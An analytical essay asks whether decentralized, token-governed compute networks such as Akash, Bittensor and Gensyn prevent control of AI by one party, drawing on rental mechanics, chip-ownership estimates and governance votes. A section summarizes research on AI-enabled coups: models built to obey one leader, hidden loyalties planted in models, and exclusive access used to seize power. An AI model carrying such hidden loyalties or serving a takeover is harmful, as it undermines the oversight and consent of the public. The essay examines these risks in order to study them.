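# Decentralized compute networks and token-governed AI: do they prevent control by one party?

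## What these networks are, and a test for control by one party

A decentralized compute network lets many owners offer machines for artificial intelligence (AI) work under shared software rules, usually with payments on a blockchain. The machines range from racks in small data centers to a single graphics card in someone's home. These projects have multiplied since 2023. Some run marketplaces where a customer rents a stranger's processor by the hour. Others pay participants for AI work that other participants score, and a few try to train one large model on machines on several continents. Many of their founders promise that no single party will control the result. Whether they can keep that promise depends on what control of AI consists of, and much of it is control of chips.

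### Why a few companies hold most of the chips

"Compute" means the chips and running time that go into training or running an AI model. People in the field measure a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose a run takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a good data-center chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ of them per second. One chip would need 5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,600 years. Ten thousand chips that split the work perfectly would need about two months, though in practice they lose some time to coordination. In a common arrangement, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model, adjusts it using a share of the data, and then reconciles it with the other copies so that they all match. Because the groups must exchange these adjustments over and over, builders have wanted the chips close together on very fast links.

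Large clusters also need a lot of electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households draw, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. A leading developer's total capacity is larger than any one run uses. OpenAI's grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026). Epoch, a research group, also estimates how many AI chips each developer has, counting different makes in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same peak speed. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. These estimates are uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could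 be anywhere from about 1 to 2.5 million. Developers also use some of this compute for purposes other than making new models, and OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute to serve its users.

Five companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. These estimates come from Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, whose dataset misses some of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers. Google divides its chips among DeepMind, other internal projects and outside customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The top developers do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, but their share may grow a lot within a few years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.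 This leaves hardware for other people to pool, at least for now, but the same five companies own much of it.

### The danger of one person in charge

Unilateral control means the ability of one person, company, government or small coordinated group to act without anyone else's consent. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of why this would matter for very capable AI. Anyone trying to seize a state illegally has always needed soldiers to obey orders, officials to run government offices and technicians to maintain the power supply. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. If AI systems could do those jobs, refusals would be much less likely to stop it.

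They describe several ways this could happen. A head of government or a company's chief executive might have AI systems built to obey only that person, and deploy them in the army or the civil service. An insider might plant a hidden loyalty in a model that other institutions later adopt in good faith. Or a small group might keep the strongest systems to itself and use them for strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design, while everyone else has only weaker ones.

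The argument holds only if AI becomes good enough to replace the people whose cooperation a coup requires, and the exclusive-access version also requires one developer to have a substantial lead. A reader who expects several developers to stay close in capability can worry less about exclusive access, though hidden loyalties would still be a problem. The same mechanism is relevant to compute networks. The old safeguard was that a coup needed many people, each of whom could refuse, and enough refusals could stop it. A network that spreads chips among thousands of owners looks as if it might restore that safeguard.

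### What the blockchain does

Most of these projects coordinate their participants through a blockchain. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) likens it to a public bulletin board where people can add entries but not remove them. Many computers keep the same record and follow a common procedure to agree on the order of the entries. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that all the computers run in the same way. It can hold money and release it when a specified condition is met, without an intermediary.

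A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain, and projects use tokens for payment, reward, voting or all three. Staking means locking up tokens to gain income or influence in a network. A validator checks other people's transactions or work, and its judgment usually counts in proportion to the tokens staked. On many blockchains, a validator that cheats forfeits some of those tokens. When token holders vote on upgrades or spending, their votes also generally count in proportion to the tokens they hold, so a person with a thousand tokens outvotes nine hundred people with one each.

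In these networks, ordinary machines do the AI computation off the blockchain, and the blockchain records who joined, who claims to have done what, and who gets paid. The work is split this way because every validator has to repeat every computation done on the blockchain, which is feasible for a payment but not for training a large model. The blockchain's guarantees cover its own records, and they extend to the machines' work only as far as a further check connects the two.

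Allen and colleagues informally define decentralization as a state in which no single entity, or small cluster of entities, can exert meaningful control over a system. They note that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". The definition is good, but it doesn't specify what is being controlled, and the projects differ a good deal on that.

### The projects, sorted by what they do

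Akash, Render and io.net are rental markets where owners list processors and customers pay to run their own workloads on them. The market does not need an AI model of its own. Sacra's market-research note *Community-Owned AI Model Platform* groups the three with Gensyn as networks that use token incentives to attract supply.

Bittensor is a reward network made up of subnets, each with its own task, owner, contributors and token. Contributors, called miners, supply machines or computation. Validators score what the miners produce, and the network pays out newly created tokens according to the scores. A customer on Akash knows what job the rented chip will do, but on Bittensor the subnet's task and scoring method determine which work is rewarded, so whoever writes them has considerable influence over thousands of machines that belong to other people.

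Training networks aim to produce one model jointly. They include Prime Intellect, Nous Research's Psyche, Pluralis, Gensyn and Covenant AI's Templar, which began as a Bittensor subnet. Prime Intellect's 2024 plan starts with pooling rented chips, moves on to joint training, and ends with a protocol for collective ownership of models. Projects do not always develop in the order they planned. Gensyn describes itself as a network for machine learning, but the live product described in Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* is Delphi, an AI-settled information market that opened in April 2026.

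The ASI Alliance belongs in a separate group. Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol formed it in 2024 to merge their tokens. Fetch.ai worked on software agents, SingularityNET ran a marketplace for AI services, and Ocean Protocol ran a marketplace for data, so the alliance mainly joined currencies and communities, and pooling chips was secondary.

Not all of these projects have a token that people can use. Akash, Render and io.net do, and so does Bittensor, whose main token is TAO. *TAO’s 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit* (Brooks, 2026) reported a sharp one-day fall in TAO's price in mid-November 2026, when the token was trading. The ASI Alliance's token was trading under the ticker FET in April 2025. According to Coinranking's *What is GensynToken (AIGENSYN)?*, Gensyn created its token in April 2026, after a sale of 3% of the supply. Gensyn intends the token for payments, staking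 and governance (Gensyn, 2025). Templar, as a Bittensor subnet, came with a subnet token.

Two of the best-known training projects were further behind. Nous Research chose the Solana blockchain for its test network, according to its *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*. Investors valued its token at $1 billion in 2025, but The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* still described the token as "yet-to-launch" in July 2026. As of May 2026, Prime Intellect's protocol was a test version on the Base blockchain, according to defi-kai's blog essay *Prime Intellect's case for decentralized AI*. Pluralis had raised $7.6 million in venture capital by mid-2025, and it is unclear whether it has a token.

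### Owning, supplying and deciding

A firm could have 10,000 shareholders and rent its machines from fifty data centers, while only its chief executive holds the password to its AI system. The chief executive alone could put the system to work and decide what it runs, so counting shareholders or suppliers would make power over the system seem much more widely spread than it is.

The shareholders could dismiss the chief executive, which is some protection, but they would need weeks to arrange a meeting, and the chief executive can type a password in seconds. For the dangers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, being able to punish the chief executive afterwards is a weak substitute for being able to withhold consent before he or she acts.

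In a small real case from Bittensor, Astrid Intelligence's *Subnet 127 update* reported that the company had sold 200,000 of that subnet's tokens for 400 TAO and kept a holding worth about 3,000 TAO. It also kept the subnet owner key. By the usual measures, the sale made ownership a little more dispersed, but Astrid retained the authority attached to the key. This isn't improper, but it means that token sales figures can be very weak evidence of who is in charge.

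A network can also draw its machines from many suppliers while one party keeps authority over them. Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when it runs across distant sites under one central coordinator, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" when it runs on machines from the community without one. They name two central points that can remain even when the machines are scattered: a single server through which all copies of the model synchronize, and an organization that assigns tasks and monitors the machines. They judged that no training protocol had become fully decentralized by mid-2025. Prime Intellect's commercial service is an example of the second arrangement. As of October 2026, according to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*, the company manages the training workers, schedules the work and synchronizes the model for customers of its hosted training.

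### The four control questions

A test for unilateral control therefore has to ask about acts. A frontier workload, in what follows, means training or running a model at the scale of the most capable systems of the day. The four control questions are:

1. Who alone can start a frontier workload?
2. Who alone can stop it?
3. Who alone can change the network's rules?
4. Who alone can copy and run the resulting model?

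"Alone" also covers a small group acting together. In the imaginary firm, the answer to the question about starting is the chief executive, no matter who owns the shares.

If one party can halt any job, it can shut rivals out, but if nobody can, a dangerous system will keep running. Kryś and colleagues expect true peer-to-peer training to make this second problem worse. The power to halt jobs is probably best held by a group large enough to resist capture and small enough to act in time, though it is hard to say in general how large that is.

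Anyone who can change a network's rules can undo a good answer to any of the other questions. A network may require wide consent for every job, but a person who can rewrite the software can remove that requirement, which is why Bittensor's administrative keys matter as much as its votes. Copying is a separate problem, because a trained model is a set of files, and someone who has the files and enough chips to run them no longer needs the network that made them.

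### A right to take part and a right to refuse

A right to take part lets a person join a network by offering a machine, submitting work, buying a token or sending a job. A right to refuse lets a person keep a workload from going ahead. Permissionless networks, which are open to anyone who meets the technical requirements, grant the right to take part but do not necessarily grant the right to refuse.

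Suppose a network has 10,000 chips and a customer needs 2,000. If the owners of 7,000 chips object and withdraw, 3,000 remain and the job still runs. Objectors would have to withdraw more than 8,000 chips to stop it. Each owner can refuse to help, but one owner's refusal doesn't stop the job as long as replacements are available. Good engineering makes it even harder for objectors to stop a job. Kryś and colleagues describe networks that reorganize and bring in a substitute when a machine drops out, and such networks can handle an owner's withdrawal on principle as well as they handle a broken machine.

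A multisig, by contrast, is an account that acts only when a set number of its key holders sign. If an action needs two signatures out of three, any two holders can block it by not signing. In general, with *n* holders and *k* required signatures, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to block an action. If a frontier workload could not begin without such signatures, the holders could veto it. They would also be a small group, so it would matter who chose them and who could replace them.

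In the blockchain tradition, by contrast, censorship resistance is a prized property. Allen and colleagues explain it as a user's assurance that a valid transaction will always get onto the chain in good time. This is valuable to someone whose bank has frozen their account. In a market for AI compute, it would also protect someone who submits a dangerous job, because nobody could refuse a valid request.

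Defenders of open networks can reasonably reply that if thousands of people can pool their machines and build models close to the best, no small group has exclusive access to powerful AI, and competition provides some of the check on power that refusal would have provided. Whether the networks can get close to the frontier is an empirical question. Even if they do, others could build competing models but would have no say over a company that trains a model in its own data center.

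The rules of an outside network don't bind that company. Suppose a network gathered every chip outside the five hyperscalers, 29% of the total on Epoch's estimate, and gave each owner a perfect veto over everything that ran on them. The five could still run whatever they liked on the other 71%. Only something outside the network, such as the law, a cloud contract or their own staff, could stop them.

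## What proponents promised between 2023 and 2026

The founders of these networks mostly hope to outgrow the hyperscalers or offer an alternative to them, rather than restrain them. Between 2023 and 2026, the founders and their investors made five promises, often several in the same essay. The promises need to be assessed separately because fulfilling each one would address a different question about control, and testing each one requires different evidence.

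| Promise | Control question it would answer | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled machines will match the large laboratories | Who can start a frontier workload | An open network trains a model that ranks with the best of its year | The laboratories' lead in training compute holds or grows |
| No one can shut off access | Who can stop a workload (the answer would be "nobody") | A model stays available after its founders or a government try to withdraw it | One company, key holder or state takes it offline |
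| Contributors will own the models | Who can copy and run a model, but only if the owners control its files | Contributors can keep an outsider from running the model | Contributors earn income while someone else holds the files |
| Many competing systems will check any single one | None of the four | Several developers stay close in capability for years | One developer pulls far ahead |
| Token voting is a fairer way to govern AI | Who can change the rules | Many people hold votes, and the results bind whoever has the administrative keys | A few holders decide the votes, or founders act without one |

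### Matching the large laboratories

In December 2023 Jake Brukhman, who runs the investment firm CoinFund, said that crypto projects would "democratize compute". He complained that Nvidia decides who gets chips and serves the biggest companies first, so individual researchers miss out. Fernau quoted him in *There's Actual Substance Behind the AI-Crypto Mashup* and noted that CoinFund had led an early funding round for Gensyn in 2022 and invested again in 2023. Brukhman stood to gain if researchers got their compute through crypto projects.

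In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis argued that a network can gather far more compute than any company, so if more compute keeps producing better models, decentralized training "will also produce the best models". Pluralis is a venture-funded company that develops this kind of training.

Long conceded that volunteers had never come close to matching a large AI company's computing power. Folding@home, which runs protein simulations on volunteers' computers, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) in March 2020. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 could deliver about 350 exaFLOPS. He thought payment would close the gap. Bitcoin pays people to run the machines that secure its blockchain, and in 2022 those machines drew about 17 gigawatts on average, some 70 times as much as Meta's chips would. Gensyn's *GPT@home*, an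 essay from about 2024, also cites Bitcoin, along with Ethereum, a blockchain whose miners drew about 8 gigawatts at their peak (roughly 70 terawatt-hours a year).

These figures show that tokens can attract an enormous amount of hardware, but they are weaker evidence about AI. A Bitcoin machine cannot train a model. It performs one fixed calculation that involves none of the arithmetic used in training, so Long had to compare watts. Ethereum is a better precedent because its miners used several million graphics processors, which can also train models. But machines that train one model together must keep exchanging updates, while miners hardly need to communicate.

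Long answered four objections that sceptics were already making:

- **Home connections are too slow.** He replied that researchers had trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters over 200-megabit links at about half the normal speed.
- **Home devices have too little memory.** A single layer of Llama 3 70B, a large model from Meta, takes up about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card.
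- **It will always cost more.** He hoped for cheap power and no cooling bills, but mainly he thought cost was secondary. Customers flock to the best model, so its owners can recover a high training cost through heavy use.
- **The network will never get big enough.** Small, specialized models would be useful from the start, he argued, and would attract machines until a large run became possible.

The reply about cost depends on the network having the best model, which is disputed. Gensyn was franker about the starting point, admitting that decentralized methods had mostly reached only 1 to 2 billion parameters, a few orders of magnitude below GPT-4. Covenant-72B has since far exceeded that size, though a model's parameter count is weak evidence of whether its makers had frontier-scale compute.

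Long set no date by which a network would win, but Gensyn gave figures that anyone can check in 2030. If the trend in training compute held, Gensyn expected the largest runs by then to take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, more than eleven times as many as OpenAI was estimated to have at the end of 2025. If a gaming card does a tenth of an H100's work, one such run would need 200 million gaming cards, not counting any loss from slow connections.

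Gensyn also predicted that paid networks like Bitcoin and Ethereum would remain several times larger than AI data centers over the coming years. Measured by electricity, the prediction still seemed to hold against any single AI developer at the end of 2025, since OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts was about a ninth of Bitcoin's 2022 figure. The amount of AI training these networks do is a more relevant measure, and mining adds nothing to it.

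Some observers draw the opposite conclusion from the same trend. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that AI is moving into ever larger data centers because greater intelligence takes ever more compute, data and energy, and that concentration of power could be the "default path". Both sides accept that scale matters, but they disagree about whether thousands of strangers can reach a larger scale than a company that can borrow billions of dollars and build in one place.

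### Access that no one can shut off

Long promised that access to base models would be "guaranteed". A base model is one that has finished its main training but has not yet been taught what to refuse. Gensyn wanted an open protocol, neutral about its users' purposes, on which they could "train whatever models they prefer". The company was building such a network, so it had a commercial interest in making it as large as possible.

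The investor Phil Bonello made a similar case for Bittensor to Fernau in December 2023. He called the network "a hydra" because, he said, a model that began to censor its answers would fall in the rankings and another would replace it. Bonello's firm, Plaintext Capital, had backed AI-related crypto projects. His argument depends on Bittensor's validators, who rank the models, disliking censorship. A few validators with large stakes who preferred censored answers could push a censored model to the top.

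Other people wanted to get around regulators. In *Import AI 351*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2023) described Shoggoth Systems, a peer-to-peer network for distributing models and other software. Its developer went by "netrunner" and could have been one person or many. Clark thought such projects were a predictable reaction to regulation, because if the law requires a license to develop something, people will find a way to develop it untraceably. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that customers of a single company can lose access.

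A network that kept this promise would shield dangerous jobs along with legitimate ones. Of these proponents, Vitalik Buterin has taken the need to stop dangerous jobs most seriously. He created Ethereum, which had a market value of about $450 billion when 80,000 Hours interviewed him, so he has an obvious interest in blockchains succeeding. But the mechanism he proposed for stopping AI relies mostly on hardware and international politics.

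In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) suggested fitting industrial AI hardware with a chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military affiliation, all sign an approval each week. The approvals would apply to every device at once, so nobody could quietly exempt a favored company or army. He wanted to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, but would support the scheme only if liability law proved too weak.

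This would be a full right to refuse, but it conflicts with what Long wants to build. Buterin left out consumer hardware to avoid putting kill switches in people's laptops, so a network of home graphics cards would keep running through the pause. That may be tolerable while such networks are small, but the pause would achieve less as they get better at training large models. Buterin called the measure a stopgap, reasoning that whatever is possible on a supercomputer will probably be possible on a laptop five years later.

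### Owning the models

Proponents meant several things by ownership. Gensyn wrote that individuals "could own a piece of the models they create", and Long's stated goal was a "publicly owned" competitor to the large providers. Collective ownership was also the final step in Prime Intellect's 2024 plan. In these versions, a contributor would get something like a share in a company, with income and perhaps a vote, but no veto.

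Ownership is also hard to reconcile with guaranteed access. If anyone can download a model's files, its contributors have no practical way to charge outsiders or turn them away, but access isn't guaranteed if contributors can turn people away. Long promised both. To deliver them, a project would need a way to serve everyone without releasing the files.

In *User-Owned AI is NEAR* (2024), Illia Polosukhin, the founder of the NEAR blockchain, objected to a world in which "a few mega-corporations" control AI and proposed NEAR as the platform for an alternative. He has a clear financial reason to want AI services there. In The Cognitive Revolution's *User-Owned AI* (2025), he discussed confidential computing, in which hardware hides data from the machine's operator, and software agents that act through smart contracts without central control.

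A NEAR AI statement, online by June 2026 and reposted as Raptor Group's *NEAR AI*, lists four guarantees that users should have: ownership of their data, the ability to prove which model ran and on what data, equal access for everyone, and AI that acts in their interests. These guarantees cover a user's dealings with an AI service and could matter a lot to that user, but they give nobody a say over what other companies train.

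### Many systems as a check on one another

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned a few days later. Varun Mathur, whose company Hyperspace was building what he called a decentralized alternative to OpenAI, concluded that "two or three people" were making decisions that affected everyone. He argued that a world with many open models would be safer than one in which the most influential models were proprietary.

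In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) gave a fuller account of this idea, which he called "polytheistic AI". The theory is that if many people and companies develop AI systems, none of them will become far more powerful than the others. He shared the fear behind it, worrying that AI could let even a five-person board keep control of a whole country. He also ran social media polls that asked whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolized by a single group. More respondents chose delay in all nine cases, by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls were small, and people who answer Buterin's polls are not a representative sample of the public.

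He still doubted that a balance among many systems would last. Ethereum's community had tried to keep any one program from running most of the network, and it took a coordinated effort to cut the share of the leading program, Prysm, from above 70% to under 45%. Many ordinary markets become monopolies without such an effort. A system that could improve itself might also pull ahead before anyone could respond.

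Long's own reasoning supports this doubt. He described a winner-take-all market, because customers can easily switch to whichever model is best. That is hard to reconcile with a lasting balance among many models. If he is right, a successful network would replace the leading company as the dominant supplier, and the important question would be who governs the network.

In January 2025 Buterin wrote that people excited about "decentralized AI" pay too little attention to defense. He argued that spreading AI widely might prevent one particular group from becoming dictators. But if attacking stays easier than defending, he wrote, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and then staying in charge.

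By February 2026 he was also making the positive case. The Cryptonomist (2026), drawing partly on a social media summary of his views, reported that he wanted intelligence spread across many actors on open infrastructure, with Ethereum as a neutral base. His blockchain would gain from that arrangement. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), published in April, he debated the risks of concentrated power with Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic. The investment firm a16z, which hosted the debate, had led Gensyn's 2023 funding round.

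### Governing AI by vote

In March 2024, Emad Mostaque resigned as chief executive of Stability AI, which makes image-generating models. He said it was time to ensure that AI "remains open and decentralized", according to PYMNTS's *Stability AI CEO Resigns and Calls for ‘Transparent’ AI Governance*. Dataconomy (2024) reported that he wanted more "transparent & distributed governance" and said that concentrated power in AI was bad for everyone.

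He was describing his own position. Silicon Republic reported that his shares carried a majority of the votes at Stability and, by his account, full control of the board. He said this was too much power for him to have. But resigning as chief executive doesn't by itself give up any votes, and there may have been other reasons for his departure. Fortune (2024), relying on interviews with 20 investors, former employees and founders, described how his relationship with two of Stability's main investors broke down. He also had a new role to announce, so his statement was partly preparation for whatever he did next.

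Mostaque called distributed governance a hard problem but thought it could be solved. Long was more confident, and wrote that decentralized training would make "true decentralized governance" of models feasible. Neither statement is an argument for weighting votes by token holdings, the usual method on blockchains.

Buterin, a leading advocate of blockchain governance, had already criticized plain token voting in 2023. From 2016 Ethereum's community used a tool called Carbonvote to gauge opinion on disputed changes. It weighted people by how much of the currency they held, and a few wealthy holders ("whales") dominated the outcome. Buterin proposed combining holdings with other signs of membership, such as attendance at events or a record of work on the software, and suggested that such improved tools could help democratize the institutions that work on AI.

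He was also cautious about putting an AI itself under this kind of collective control. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap*, he wrote in a January 2024 essay that a single decentralized AI that other applications could trust would be the hardest combination of crypto and AI to get right, though promising for safety.

### Whether AI needs a token

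Some early critics thought the combination of crypto and AI was a sales pitch. Breitman (2023), in *Beware of crypto grifters looking to crash the AI party*, predicted a wave of tokens for buying access to AI models, tokens that reward people for handing over personal data, and tokens with little more to offer than "AI" or "GPT" in the name. Kathleen Breitman co-founded the Tezos blockchain, so she was not opposed to crypto, but she did have a competing product. She argued that blockchain tokens are not especially suited to paying for a language model, because "cryptocurrency is accounting software".

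Her example of Helium is the most relevant one for compute networks. Helium paid people in tokens to buy and run wireless hotspots, much as these networks pay people to run processors. Its reputation suffered because the economics were shaky for hotspot owners and there was evidence of spoofing, and a compute network could fail in the same two ways.

Part of her forecast came true quickly. Fernau reported that the market value of AI-related tokens had passed $9 billion by December 2023. By March 2024, CoinDesk's *AI+Crypto* (2024) was questioning whether surging tokens such as Fetch.ai's FET were a good way to invest in AI.

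Brukhman responded to this kind of criticism by arguing that compute is scarce and crypto can supply it. Mathur conceded more. He predicted that 99% of decentralized AI would happen without a token, and that only the few people who wanted to offer a better service would be paid. He set no deadline, and his prediction can't be checked until someone decides what counts as decentralized AI. Gensyn, which went on to launch its own token in 2026, acknowledged that the main pitfall of paying people in tokens is that a network can attract many machines and very few customers.

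## Renting machines through a marketplace, and who can refuse a job

In a rental market, each job is a separate sale, so it is fairly easy to see who buys, who sells and who could have refused the job. Akash is a good example because it records its orders, bids and leases on a public blockchain.

### One rental on Akash

Suppose a customer wants to rent one Nvidia GPU (a graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI work) to run a language model. The steps below follow Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*.

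1. The customer writes a file that lists the processors, memory and storage the job needs and the highest price they will pay.
2. They submit it with a deposit of at least about 5 ACT. ACT is a credit pegged to the US dollar, and customers get it with a credit card or by destroying ("burning") some of Akash's own token, AKT. The deposit goes into escrow, an account that pays out only under the blockchain's rules.
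3. An order opens for about five minutes. Providers, who own or operate the machines, usually bid within two.
4. The customer accepts a bid. This creates a lease, which fixes the price and reserves the hardware.
5. The customer sends the provider a manifest, a detailed description of the software to run. The provider downloads the software, packaged in what programmers call a container, and starts it, typically within a minute.
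6. The escrow account pays the provider for every new block on the chain, about every six seconds.
7. The lease ends when the customer closes it, the deposit runs out or the provider closes it.

A provider wins a lease before it knows what it will be running. Its software bids automatically after checking such things as the GPU model, the region and the free capacity, according to Akash Network's *Bid Engine Service*. The manifest, which describes the job, is sent to the provider after it wins the lease, over a direct connection, and never appears on the blockchain, according to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*. A provider that objects to certain uses therefore has to accept a job and inspect it before rejecting it.

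A provider on Akash Network can close a lease without giving a specific reason. Akash Network's *Lease Management* lists four codes that a provider can record when it closes a lease, and one of them is "Unspecified provider reason". Providers can also block particular container images, which Akash Network's *Operations* lists as a routine task.

Until June 2026, a provider could only end a lease immediately, with no way to give notice on the blockchain. Under Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, a customer can now require a notice period of between one hour and 30 days, and only providers that offer it can bid. The provider keeps earning the full rate during the notice period but can't close the lease. Because it agrees to this before seeing the manifest, it could be committed for a month to a job it would have refused. It could still stop running the job, since the rule governs only what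 the blockchain will record, and the customer would then have to rent elsewhere.

### What each party can see

| Party | What it can see | What it can refuse or end |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Before the lease, the size of the job and the price limit; afterwards, the software, its settings and its logs | It can decline to bid, and it can close the lease, after notice if it agreed to give notice |
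| Validators of the blockchain | Orders, bids, accounts and payments | One validator can delay a transaction briefly; validators with over a third of the stake can halt the chain, but the rented machine would stay on |
| Token holders | The same public record | They have no vote on individual jobs, but they can vote on rules, upgrades and spending |

The provider is the only one of these three that can look inside a job. Akash Network's *Akash Provider* describes monitoring users' applications as an obligation. But looking at software doesn't necessarily reveal its purpose. The same language model files can be used to draft insurance letters or fraudulent emails, and a provider would have to read its customers' traffic to know which. Most customers would regard that as a serious breach of privacy.

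Confidential computing would make it even harder to refuse a job. Allen and colleagues explain that it can hide a program, its input and its output, revealing only what the program's author chose to reveal. Akash added an option of this kind in July 2026 but lacked tools for attestation (proof to the customer that the protection is real), according to the job board Simplify's *Akash Network*, which is a weak source. If the option comes to work well, both a hospital and someone who wants to run a dangerous program could rent a stranger's GPU with much less worry.

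Customers can also refuse providers by restricting their orders to those an auditor has approved. Akash Network says anyone may act as an auditor. In practice, auditing was very centralized in 2024, when it told community providers that one person would vet them and one Akash address would sign the approval. That person could not bar a provider from the market, but could cut it off from every customer who required this approval.

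### How Render, io.net and Bittensor differ

Render began with 3D graphics, and its customers pay for finished work. They submit a job, the network assigns it to people with spare GPUs, and those people earn tokens once their output passes a check. A GPU owner may see only part of the job, and if one owner drops out, the network can give that part to another.

On io.net, a customer can combine GPUs from several suppliers into one cluster through the company's platform. This makes larger jobs practical, but it also lets the company turn a customer away before any supplier hears of the job. io.net claimed more than 300,000 verified GPUs in early 2026, according to a TXID News article that has visible errors elsewhere. The article added that figures on how many were in use "remain opaque". Such claims are hard to assess from outside, particularly since token rewards give people a reason to report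 machines that don't exist.

Bittensor's computing subnets also pay machine owners for good scores, so a machine may earn money even if few customers want to rent it. If validators with enough stake score a machine at zero, it can keep running, but its owner loses this income and will probably leave. The subnet owner has similar influence through the scoring rules.

### How large Akash is, and who supplies it

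Akash Network reported more than 1,000 GPUs for 2025, with an average of 60% in use. The later figures are much smaller. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* summarizes a report by the research firm Messari on the first quarter of 2026. The figures below for the previous quarter are calculated from the percentage changes in that summary. The mid-2026 row comes from IndieBuidl's *Akash Network AKT*, an anonymous blog post that cites Akash's own live data.

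| Period | Active providers | GPUs | GPUs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 63 | about 790 | about 200 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 58 | 334 | 84 |
| Mid-2026 | 61 | 249 | 119 |

These are small numbers. Akash's whole stock of GPUs in mid-2026 was about one seven-thousandth of the H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI at the end of 2025, even if every one of them had been as fast as an H100. Nobody could start a frontier workload there, because the chips don't exist on the network. (TokenPost also put GPU utilization in the first quarter at 33.7%, but 84 out of 334 is 25%.)

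Lease revenue on Akash fell 45% in the first quarter of 2026, to $253,250, or about $2,800 a day. On the company's website, *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026) instead emphasized that total spending on compute since the network began had passed $5 million. Revenue showed signs of recovery by the summer. IndieBuidl cites a governance proposal saying that daily revenue rose from about $2,300 in February to $4,950 in May, though that was still below the more than $13,000 Akash had reported for one day in February 2025.

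Demand is low across the sector. Blockworks Research's *Financializing the AI Supply Chain* put the yearly on-chain revenue of compute networks at about $80 million in 2026, while their tokens were together worth about $7.5 billion. Akash's token was worth 68 times its trailing revenue and Render's 630 times. Investors evidently paid these prices because they expected more customers later. Lower prices might attract those customers, and Akash says it is 70–85% cheaper than an Amazon service for running models, but Allen and colleagues think the field still needs more rigorous cost comparisons with centralized providers.

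Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the average number of GPUs fell by 57.5%, while the average number of providers fell by only 8%. Unless nearly every provider cut back at once, a few of them must have held a large share of the GPUs.

Expiring contracts may explain much of the drop. By early 2026, Overclock Labs, the company that founded Akash, had used community funds to bring on more than 1,100 high-end GPUs. It warned in *PIP3.5 — GPU Capacity Maintenance via Provider Incentive Program* that several of the GPU contracts were about to expire and that the machines would leave without more funding. It asked token holders for $789,768 from the community pool towards keeping 120 Nvidia GPUs for another year. If all 120 were online in mid-2026, one company's contracts covered nearly half of the network. Token holders do not vote on individual jobs, but votes like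 this one decide whether the machines stay on the network.

Most of the serious hardware is probably in commercial data centers, though these counts don't show the exact share. Akash defines a provider as "a data center or infrastructure operator", and TokenPost describes Akash's supply as historically skewed towards data centers. The review site Own Your Mind called the number of providers "objectively thin" and reported a plan for protocol-owned machines in enterprise data centers, run by vetted operators. The plan would probably make the service more reliable, but it would also concentrate supply further.

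### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose 100 providers could each host a small job, and each refuses it independently with probability 0.9. On average ten will accept, and the customer needs only one. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. With Akash's 58 providers in early 2026 and the same refusal probability, it is about 0.2%.

If a job needs 80% of the network, though, providers with just over 20% of the capacity can block it, even if all the others are willing to run it. In general, a job that needs a share *s* of the capacity can't run if providers with more than 1 − *s* refuse it. The table gives the chance that a job goes ahead on a network of 100 equal providers that decide independently.

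| Providers the job needs | Each refuses with probability 0.9 | Each refuses with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.997% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 55% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 0.2% | almost 100% |
| 80 | almost 0% | 2% |

In the bottom right cell, the job nearly always fails even though each provider is more likely than not to accept it. Refusal is therefore a strong check on jobs that are large relative to the network, but a very weak one on small jobs. This is encouraging if the main worry is one enormous training run, but much less so if an already trained model can do harm on a single GPU.

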